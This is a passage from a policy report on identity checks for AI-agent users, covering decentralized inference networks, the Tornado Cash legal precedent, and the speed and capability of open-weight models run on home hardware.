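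Anthropic separates the two kinds of data. Its verification partner, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models, though it can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. This reduces the damage from a breach of Anthropic's systems, but both companies must still respond to valid legal demands. Users also have to trust a second company, and SC Media notes that some have criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

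Strict identity checks could also lead privacy-minded customers to lose much more privacy than they would by showing an ID. Someone who doesn't want to show a passport can use a proxy service instead, and some of these services save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training.

A common reply to the privacy objection is that companies should check identity only when the risk is high, as OpenAI does for certain models and Anthropic does after signs of abuse. Most people would then never have to identify themselves. A company can ask for ID before granting access to a dangerous capability without studying anyone's behaviour, but to react to signs of abuse it has to monitor everyone, including the people it never asks for ID. It will also sometimes flag an innocent customer, such as a traveller whose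 connection appears to come from an unsupported country.

Identity checks made after signs of abuse are also better at stopping misuse than at identifying the person responsible. Suppose a seller's complaint leads Anthropic to the buyer's account, and the company asks for a passport. An honest buyer can clear up the misunderstanding by sending it, but a swindler can abandon the account and open another, leaving the company with a false name and perhaps a stolen card number.

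If lawmakers want to know who the user was in such cases, identity has to be checked before the misuse. They could require the check at sign-up and let an independent company hold the documents until a court orders their release, which resembles the car registration model for agents. This would help to trace careless swindlers who use closed models, but it would mean collecting documents from millions of people who have done nothing wrong. It would help less with open-weight models, because a swindler can buy access to the same model from a host that doesn't check identity.

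## Decentralized inference networks

In Arrangement C, the laptop buyer's agent sends its prompts to a decentralized inference network, in which strangers' machines run an open-weight model. A law can require a hosting company that skips identity checks to start checking, but this arrangement may leave no such company to regulate. Some of these networks split one copy of a model across several machines, while others give each job to a single machine. The difference affects how fast an agent can work and who has a record of its work.

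### One model on many machines

A language model is a stack of layers, and different computers can run different layers. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) used this to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on graphics cards each much too small to hold the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM fills 352 GB of memory, or 44 cards with 8 GB each. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, reduces this to 22 cards at 8 bits.

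The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A session on Petals runs as follows:

1. The machines announce in a shared directory which layers they hold. The user's computer, called the client, picks a chain of machines that together hold all the layers and respond quickly.
2. The client converts the prompt into lists of numbers, using a small part of the model that it stores itself, and sends them to the first machine.
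3. Each machine runs its layers, and the results travel on to the next machine.
4. The client receives the final output, works out how likely each possible next token is, picks one and sends it through the chain again.

Because volunteers' machines often drop out, the client keeps a copy of what it sent to each one so that a replacement can catch up.

None of these steps requires a name. The example program that Borzunov and colleagues published opens a session without an account or a key. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later network of this type, in which a new machine publishes an ID number and its memory capacity, then reports its current speed every second or two. Clients use this information to choose machines, but it doesn't identify the owners.

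The owners can still learn something about a customer. A machine that deals directly with the client can log the client's network address. The owner of the first layers can probably read the prompt too, because the table that turns tokens into numbers is public and the owner can use it to turn the numbers back into tokens. That owner also sees each new token when the client sends it back for the next step. Owners of later layers receive numbers that are harder to turn back into text.

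An investigator following up a seller's complaint would first have to find out that the buyer had used this network, and then which of its machines had held the model's first layers that day. The investigation would end with that machine's owner, perhaps a student with a gaming PC, who had no reason to keep a log.

### How distance slows a model down

Each token has to pass through the whole chain before the client can start on the next. Suppose the chain has eight machines and each adds 50 milliseconds of network delay:

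8 × 0.05 seconds = 0.4 seconds per token

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 tokens per second

The real speed would be lower, since the machines also need time to compute. At 2.5 tokens a second, a 100-token message to a seller takes 40 seconds. If the model first reasons for 3,000 tokens, that adds 20 minutes.

Measured speeds are in the same range. The table's 14-server test comes from Borzunov and colleagues. The tests on T4 and RTX 3090 cards, which simulate network delay, come from a follow-up, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). The last row comes from *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* by Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), who built BloomBee, a faster successor to Petals.

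| Model | Machines | Network | Tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers in Europe and North America | Real internet | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Three with T4 cards | Round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Three with T4 cards | Round trip of 100 ms | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, ten users at once | Ten with RTX 3090 cards | Round trip of 100 ms | 0.34 |
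| LLaMA, 30 billion, 32 requests at once | Three with RTX 5090 cards | 20 Mbps links | About 2 (67 in total) |

The simplest remedy is to shorten the chain. Using two machines instead of eight raises the maximum speed in the example to 10 tokens a second. Tong and colleagues' scheduler therefore uses as few machines per chain as it can and keeps each chain within one region. They tested it on seven graphics cards in separate data centers, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds, so home connections would probably give worse results.

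Batching sends many requests through the chain together, which raises the network's total output but does little for any one agent. In Chen and colleagues' test, 32 requests together produced 67 tokens a second, so each user got only about two. Even that speed depended on BloomBee compressing the data and splitting the batch so that a card could work on one part while another was in transit. Together these techniques raised output by 76 percent on the 20 Mbps links.

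Speculative decoding could help a single agent more. A small model on the client guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass through the chain. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the ceiling of 2.5 tokens a second rises to 7.5.

But speculation also requires sending the guesses between machines. In Chen and colleagues' setup, one step for 32 requests sends 416 KB from one machine to the next, which takes about 0.17 seconds at 20 Mbps. With sixteen guesses per request, it would send 6.7 MB and take 2.7 seconds. The large model would have to accept all sixteen every time just to make up for the extra transfer time. BloomBee drops unlikely guesses after the first machine and turns speculation off when the connection is too slow. In the main tests, speculation was the best choice only on a 45 Gbps data-center network. It is more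 likely to help with a single request, which sends far less data than a batch of 32.

Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents overnight. An agent bargaining over second-hand laptops can also tolerate delays, because a seller who answers after three hours won't notice that the agent took five minutes to reply. An agent clicking through hundreds of web pages would be very slow on such a network.

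### Whole jobs for single machines

A network can avoid the chain's delay by giving each job to one machine with enough memory for the whole model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists Akash, io.net and Theta as decentralized networks that supply computing power. On Akash, machine owners bid for a customer's job and the customer accepts one bid. This resembles renting on a GPU marketplace, except that a blockchain handles the contract and the payment.

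According to *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026), users of such networks pay for what they use in cryptocurrency, and smart contracts record and settle the deals. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a payment or instruction. The blockchain keeps a lasting public record of which wallet address paid which. An ordinary host's billing records are private but usually contain a name or card number, whereas a wallet address is only a string of characters.

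Chutes is an inference service that works without an auction. It runs on Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for AI work. According to TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor, Chutes owns no data centers. People with GPUs register as "miners", and customers reach all of them through one API. Other participants, called validators, score the miners' work.

Bittensor then pays out newly created TAO according to the scores. Each subnet is a section of Bittensor devoted to one kind of task. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that miners receive 41 percent of a subnet's payout, validators 41 percent and the subnet's owner 18 percent. In March 2026 Bittensor had 128 active subnets, each with at most 256 miners and validators.

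Participants appear in these systems as wallets. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of how concentrated power is in Bittensor, examines how many wallets would have to collude to control a subnet. The number of people required could be smaller, since one person can own many wallets.

Low prices are part of the appeal. In late 2025 Theta advertised savings of 50 to 70 percent, and Akash reported 70 to 85 percent compared with Amazon's cloud, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, though both companies were promoting their own networks. Chutes claims a similar advantage, but BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, cites an analysis in which Chutes would cost 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as centralized services without its subsidy of newly created TAO. If the subsidy shrinks, customers who only want cheap output have little reason to stay, and those who remain would include people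 willing to pay extra to avoid identity checks.

### Checking a stranger's work

A machine owner paid for each answer can increase their profit by secretly running a smaller model. The customer would see only a slightly worse answer. Networks of strangers therefore need a way to check which model ran, and researchers have proposed several.

The most direct check is to run the same request again. *DiFR* (2025) describes how an auditor can ask a host for the most likely token at every step, then replay the request on a trusted copy of the model. The two outputs should agree almost everywhere. A host that uses the wrong model will do so for many customers, so a few random checks can reveal it.

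*VeriLLM* (2025) adapts this idea to decentralized networks. Each machine's operator must publish a fingerprint of its intermediate results before learning which of them an auditor will inspect, so the operator can't correct them afterwards. The operator also can't tell tests from real requests, and so can't do the work properly only when tested.

If two machines run the same request and at least one is honest, an auditor doesn't need to repeat the whole computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that settles which machine is right when their claims conflict. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so doubling the size adds roughly one round.

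Cryptographic proofs can go further but have required a lot of computation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the zkLLM system needs up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters. A lighter scheme by Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, in *TensorCommitments* (2026), adds less than 1 percent to the time a host needs to run LLaMA 2. Customers can also test a host without its cooperation by comparing a sample of its answers with answers from the genuine model. In tests described in *From Models to Services*, this typically detected a distorted model 77 percent of the time with ten samples per prompt.

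All these methods verify the computation but not the customer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), its proof establishes that the host has a record of a computation that fits the published model, and that this computation produced the given response to the given request, within set tolerances. The proof would be equally valid if the request came from an honest buyer, a fraudster or an AI agent.

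Verification can help a little with tracing. In VeriLLM, every machine signs the results it passes on, so an investigator with the records could find out which machines' keys signed the results for a request. Identifying the customer would still require a record of who sent the request.

### Where the traffic goes

A duty is easier to enforce if most customers reach these networks through the same few access points. The available figures suggest that they do, but nearly all come from companies that benefit from reporting large numbers.

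According to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026), seven AI providers with ties to cryptocurrency processed 7.5 times as many tokens in October as in January. The article doesn't name the data set behind the 226 billion total. One provider, Venice, handled about 87 billion tokens a day through the aggregator OpenRouter. If the two figures measure the same thing, Venice handled about 38 percent of the total.

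*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) uses Venice as an example of a reseller. Venice isn't a network of volunteers, and it can ask its customers for identification like any other inference host. "Crypto-native" is thus a much wider category than "decentralized", and decentralized networks probably handle fewer than the 226 billion tokens.

Chutes developer Jon Durbin says in TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* that the service once processed about 160 billion tokens in a day. He has an interest in making it look successful, and a peak is weak evidence of normal daily volume. He also says the cheap GPUs Chutes used then, at around $0.77 an hour for an Nvidia H200, have largely disappeared.

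These numbers are small compared with OpenRouter's own. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or about 36 trillion a day. Keys that the company classifies as agents' accounted for 79 percent of the month's tokens. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) ranks the hosts behind OpenRouter by their traffic on 27 November. Neither Chutes nor Venice is among the top fifteen, and the fifteenth host handled about 610 billion tokens that day.

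A gateway like OpenRouter can cut off a host quickly. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore sent AI hosts prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts. Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, which runs models only under confidential computing. AtlasCloud's traffic on OpenRouter fell by 100 percent in a week, according to Vantage's figures.

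OpenRouter could also threaten to disconnect hosts and resellers that don't identify their customers. Disconnected hosts can still sell access directly, so the threat works only on those that depend on OpenRouter for business.

Encryption also limits what a gateway can do. Under confidential computing, the customer can encrypt a prompt so that only the approved code on the host's machine can read it. The gateway would still know which customer sent the request and when, but it couldn't search its logs for the words in a seller's complaint. According to Miller, hosts specializing in confidential computing receive 0.5 percent or less of OpenRouter's traffic, although OpenAI is also testing the technique.

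Networks without a gateway may not appear in any of these statistics. If five friends use the Petals software to link their gaming PCs, no company counts their tokens.

### Who could carry an identity duty

At least five parties have some influence over a decentralized network, and each of them knows something different about its customers.

| Party | What it could record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
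| Worker (the machine's owner) | Time of the request, the sender's address and often the prompt | Rarely knows the customer and may live in any country |
| Gateway | Account, payment and time; the prompt unless it is encrypted | Customers can choose another gateway or connect directly |
| Wallet or other front end | Wallet address, and a name if it asks for one | Customers can use different software |
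| Issuer of the cryptocurrency | The wallets that first received coins | Coins change hands without the issuer |
| Protocol developers | Usually nothing about individual requests | Can change new versions, but users may keep the old one |

The gateway is the obvious enforcement point because it deals with customers before the work starts and can refuse service. For Chutes, whoever runs the API could ask customers for identification without involving the miners. The duty would resemble the one for routers and other inference hosts, and calling a network "decentralized" would not justify an exemption.

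Workers could support such a duty by accepting only requests signed by an approved gateway. Miners wouldn't have to check identities themselves, just as a private owner on a GPU marketplace could rely on the platform's checks. On Bittensor, a subnet's owner might enforce this by having validators give low scores to miners who serve unsigned requests. But the owner would need a reason to turn customers away, and a law can give the owner one only if the owner lives where the law applies.

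Issuers and wallet developers are further from the event. Many customers first buy their coins on a cryptocurrency exchange, which often has to verify their identities under anti-money-laundering law. An investigator can follow the coins on the public blockchain from the exchange to the network. A customer can break this trail with a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins and pays them out to new addresses. The best-known mixer, Tornado Cash, has also been the main test of what American authorities can legally do about software that nobody operates.

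### The Tornado Cash precedent

Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury accused it of facilitating more than $7 billion in illicit transactions, some linked to North Korean hackers. The sanctions also covered certain wallet addresses and the address of the Tornado Cash website, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024). Six users sued the Treasury and lost in the district court.

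They won on appeal. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the contracts were not "property" under the sanctions laws (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). According to the law firm BCLP, the court reasoned that the Treasury's power extended only to property, and that the contracts didn't qualify because the people behind Tornado Cash had permanently given up control of the code, so nobody could change it or exclude anyone from using it. In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list.

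The developers' criminal cases continued separately. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024. American prosecutors had charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023 with money laundering and sanctions violations. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the other charges. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

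Prosecutors have an easier case when a mixer has an operator. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

In an inference network, the *Van Loon* ruling would protect only the contracts that settle payments, and only if nobody can alter them. Tornado Cash's contracts keep running on Ethereum even if their developers want them to stop. But a language model runs only while someone supplies a GPU and electricity, and that person can switch the machine off or refuse a customer. A gateway's operator can do the same. BCLP points out that many organizations behind decentralized networks keep some control over their services, in which case the court's reasoning would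 probably not apply.

The Fifth Circuit also decided only whether the Treasury could block a piece of code as property. That question is narrower than the one raised by an identity duty, which requires a person or company to keep records. Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud companies rests on the same kind of emergency powers as the sanctions, but it would apply to those who offer computing, so it would not depend on whether code is property.

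Storm's conviction is more relevant to developers, but it doesn't directly apply to inference networks. The jury convicted him under a law on businesses that move money, and selling a model's output requires no comparable license. If Congress made inference providers identify their customers, prosecutors could argue that developers who also run a network's website and earn money from it are providers. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case against someone who only publishes code.

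Even a successful prosecution would leave the software in circulation. People who wanted to avoid an identified gateway could start a private network with an open-weight model, but they would have to supply their own machines. They would also face the delays of a long chain of machines, unless one of them owned a computer that could run the whole model.

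## Capable models on laptops and workstations

In arrangement D, the laptop buyer runs both the harness and an open-weight model on his own computer, so a rule that requires hosts to identify their customers doesn't cover him. How much this matters depends on how capable such locally run models are and how many people use them.

### Who is left after the download

The buyer downloads a free program and a file containing the model's weights. After that, the model runs without a network connection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists the controls that developers permanently lose when they release a model's weights, including the ability to monitor all use of the model, ban users or withdraw it. Before release, developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often undo this easily.

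Some developers limit a model's abilities before releasing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that attack a software flaw. This may make a model less dangerous, but it doesn't help identify who is using the model.

The download site, the internet provider and the websites the agent visits still have some contact with the buyer. A download site such as Hugging Face can log the IP address of whoever downloads a model, the time and, if the site requires a login, the account. A government could require the site to check the identity of anyone who downloads a capable model. But the buyer may download the model months before his agent writes to a seller, and the site doesn't learn what he does with it. He can also copy the file from a friend or get it from a site in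 another country.

The internet provider knows who pays for the connection, but it has less evidence that an agent is running than the cloud company has in arrangement A. The harness no longer contacts a model company, so the provider sees only encrypted traffic to a trading site, and people in the home may visit such sites themselves.

The trading site receives the messages themselves, along with the buyer's username and IP address. It may also notice that he answers sellers within seconds at four in the morning. It is the best placed of the three to suspect an agent, and it can ask account holders for identification whatever machine they use.

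If a seller complains, investigators can usually trace the IP address to a home internet subscriber, just as they would for a human fraudster. A careless swindler at home may therefore be easier to find than one who rents a server under a false name. However, the subscriber may be the swindler's landlord or a relative, and a VPN would also hide the home IP address. A government could also require manufacturers to build checks into the workstation's chips or operating system.

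### What fits in memory

A model runs fastest when all its parameters fit in the graphics card's own memory. The space they need is:

Memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For a model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each:

27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB

Actual files are somewhat larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives a size of about 17 GB for the 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. That is about 5 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the model takes up more than 50 GB, too much for any gaming card.

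The model also needs memory for its context, the text it is currently processing. It stores intermediate results for every token so it doesn't have to recalculate them. An agent needs a lot of this memory because its record of messages and actions keeps growing.

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that a context of 8,000 tokens takes about 7 GB of memory and one of 20,000 tokens about 16 GB. With the shorter context and another 2 GB for the software, a 24 GB card could hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card one of up to about 40 billion.

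Newer models can use much less memory for context. In April 2026 Hessling ran a 19 GB version of the earlier Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. With room for 65,536 tokens of context, eight times as many as Epoch AI had assumed, it used 22.1 GB in total. The context and everything else besides the model therefore needed only about 3 GB. A context of that length can hold roughly 49,000 English words, probably enough for the whole negotiation over twenty laptops.

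Larger models are often sparse, meaning they divide their parameters into groups and use only a few for each token. The machine still has to store all the parameters, so a sparse model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 GB at 4 bits. It doesn't fit on a gaming card, but it fits easily on a workstation whose processor and graphics chip share 128 GB of memory.

A user can also put part of a sparse model in the computer's ordinary memory. In *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next in Strata on an RTX 4090*, Ganglani (2026) describes running a 125-billion-parameter model this way with a single 24 GB card. The sparse Qwen 4 35B-A3B came out on 3 December 2026. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports that the model's 4-bit download is 35 GB, including an 11.5 GB lookup table that can stay in ordinary memory or on a solid-state drive. The model runs even on an RTX 3060, a gaming card with 12 GB.

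The best open-weight models are far too large to run on laptops or workstations. Maier calls Kimi K3.1 Pro a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about three trillion parameters, and its predecessor had 2.8 trillion.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits, by the formula | Where it fits, leaving aside context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 125 billion | 62.5 GB | One 128 GB workstation |
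| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | Five 128 GB workstations |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eleven 128 GB workstations |

### How fast a home machine can write

A dense model, the opposite of a sparse one, reads all its parameters from memory for every token it writes. Its speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second:

Highest speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

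The RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the formula gives:

1,792 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 130 tokens per second

With the actual 17 GB file, the ceiling falls to about 105. The next table compares such ceilings with speeds measured on 27-billion-parameter models. The website StorageReview tested the Dell and Corsair machines, as reported in Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). Bartlett measured the RTX 3090 in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (2026). The RTX 5090 result comes from *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the download page for a 4-bit version made for that card. The comparison is rough because the tests used different software and settings.

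| Hardware | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Ceiling with a 17 GB file (tokens per second) | Measured speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell desktop with Nvidia's GB10 chip | 273 | 16 | 11.0 |
| Corsair desktop with Intel's Arc Pro B70 card | 608 | 36 | 19.8 |
| RTX 3090 gaming card | 936 | 55 | 44 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,792 | 105 | 80.6 |

At 44 tokens a second, the buyer's agent writes a 100-token message in just over two seconds. If the model first reasons for 3,000 tokens, the buyer waits another 68 seconds, compared with 20 minutes on the eight-machine chain in the decentralized example.

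Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process many prompt tokens each time it goes through its parameters. Bartlett's card read a prompt at 1,540 tokens a second, 35 times as fast as it wrote. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026) describes a home server with two RTX 5090s that read about 224 million tokens in a day and wrote 2.25 million. The server had already stored the results for 182 million of the input tokens, so those needed hardly any computation.

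Speculative decoding can exceed the formula's maximum speed because the formula assumes that each pass through the parameters produces one token. The RTX 5090 in the table reached 155.8 tokens a second with a small model proposing tokens in advance. The proposed tokens stay on one computer, which avoids the transfer delays that limit this technique on decentralized networks.

For a sparse model, only the parameters in use count towards the bytes read per token. Suppose a model with 120 billion parameters uses 5 billion for each token, roughly the proportions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 2025. On a 128 GB workstation with the GB10 chip:

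Memory needed: 120 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 GB

Read per token: 5 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 2.5 GB

Highest speed: 273 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 110 tokens per second

A dense model of the same size could generate at most 4.6 tokens a second on this machine. Sparse models therefore make workstations with large but fairly slow memory much more useful. Ganglani's setup peaked at about 100 tokens a second. InsiderLLM measured about 127 for Qwen 4 35B-A3B on an RTX 3090 and 34 on the smaller RTX 3060.

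The Corsair desktop costs $3,999.99, but capable models also run on cheaper hardware. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* (Downing, 2026) describes a machine that a hobbyist built from three discarded data-center cards for $1,042. The machine ran the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model at about 100 tokens a second. A $5,399 Mac Studio was slightly faster with short contexts but slower once the context reached 64,000 tokens. At $1 an hour, renting a GPU continuously would cost as much as the hobbyist's machine after 43 days, ignoring electricity.

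### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag. If today's best open model scores as well as the best closed model did six months ago, the lag is six months. The estimate depends on which open models researchers include and how they define catching up.

The 2025 analysis by Epoch AI is the most relevant to arrangement D because it includes only open models that fit on one gaming card. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best scores of these models over time and another through the best scores of any model, then measured the average lag between them. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, and just over 7 months on two sets of exam-style questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It was 12.4 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

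Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months and warned that it may be longer in practical use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The analysis also left out models that have to keep some parameters in ordinary memory, so setups like Ganglani's might shorten the lag a little, though they would run more slowly.

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards produced a newer estimate for open-weight models of any size, announced in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 1 June. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

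This test is lenient toward open models because the scores are uncertain and an open model counts as having caught up if it wins at least 5 percent of simulated comparisons. If the open model must have the higher score, Epoch AI estimates the lag at six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

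The same data give a rough estimate of the lag for a model small enough to run on a home computer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, apparently a hosted version of a sparse model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind by the stricter test. The much larger Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, between o3 and GPT-5, so it was at least six months behind on the same date. On these figures, fitting the model into a home computer added roughly four months to the lag. The scores are too uncertain for a more precise estimate, but ten months is within Epoch AI's earlier range for gaming cards.

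Estimates of the lag tend to be longer for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers hacking and defence, and found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's July study had put GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

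*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Between releases, a lag measured this way grows by one day every day, so published estimates differ partly because researchers measured on different dates.

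| Estimate | Open models included | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Those that fit on one gaming card | Four general benchmarks | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Any size | Combined index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Any size | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
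| Raschka, December 2026 | Any size | Combined index | 93 days |

Raschka's 93-day lag is the most recent figure, but it is little guide to what the laptop buyer can run on his workstation, because it would take about eleven of those machines to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a model he can run himself, a lag of about a year is a more reasonable estimate, even before allowing for benchmarks that overstate what such models can do.

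### Why public benchmarks may understate the gap

Developers of both open and closed models may fail to remove public benchmark questions from their training data, or may train on very similar tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models, but he considers it naive to attribute their success to this focus alone.

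*How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. For each benchmark, the researchers set target scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each target. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

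Some of this difference may come from the tests themselves. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep their questions private, and the hosts' software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Some private benchmarks have also been partly exposed to the developers of closed models. Both problems would make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

Imperfect software is less of an objection when estimating what people can run at home, because home users have the same problem. They also usually compress the model through quantization, which can make it less accurate, while benchmark scores often describe the uncompressed version. The page for the 4-bit Qwen model reports that two compressed versions each scored 75 percent, but the test had only 20 questions and didn't include the original model. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 20 percentage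 points either way, so the test can't show how much compression reduces accuracy.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models on coding, research and other agent work. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. The newer Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

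### Long tasks

An agent may have to take hundreds of steps without losing track of its goal, which short exam questions don't test. AISI tested this ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On attacks like this, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind the best closed models, compared with four months on AISI's shorter tasks.

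AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Lambert noticed a similar weakness in everyday use, where open models handled long contexts less well and users had to restart their agents more often.

Another way to measure the gap is by the length of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time a human would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports on a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks. This length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

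GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are much too large for a gaming card. There is little evidence on how well models that fit on home hardware handle long tasks. Hessling's tests included agent-style reasoning, but the 19 runs averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens each, so they can't have been very long. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* who programs with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B reports that Qwen takes over a lot of boring work but needs tight supervision.

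Hardware is probably not the main obstacle. The home server with two RTX 5090s processed 226 million tokens in a day. At that rate it could reach AISI's token limit for one attempt at the network attack in about eleven hours, although the time would depend on how much the model had to write.

An agent can be useful or harmful without matching the best closed models. If home-sized models are about a year behind, they are now close to the closed models of late 2025. Those include Claude Opus 4.5, the model to which most experts date the start of reliable agents, as Cloutier and colleagues note. Benchmark scores may overstate how close home-sized models are, but bargaining over laptops is much easier than breaking into a company network. Each conversation is short, and the harness can keep a list of sellers, prices and promises outside the model. A home-sized model can probably do this job today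 for an honest buyer or a swindler.

### How many people run their own models

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who run models at home. The available figures cover exposed servers, downloads and interest in agent software, and none of them measures arrangement D.

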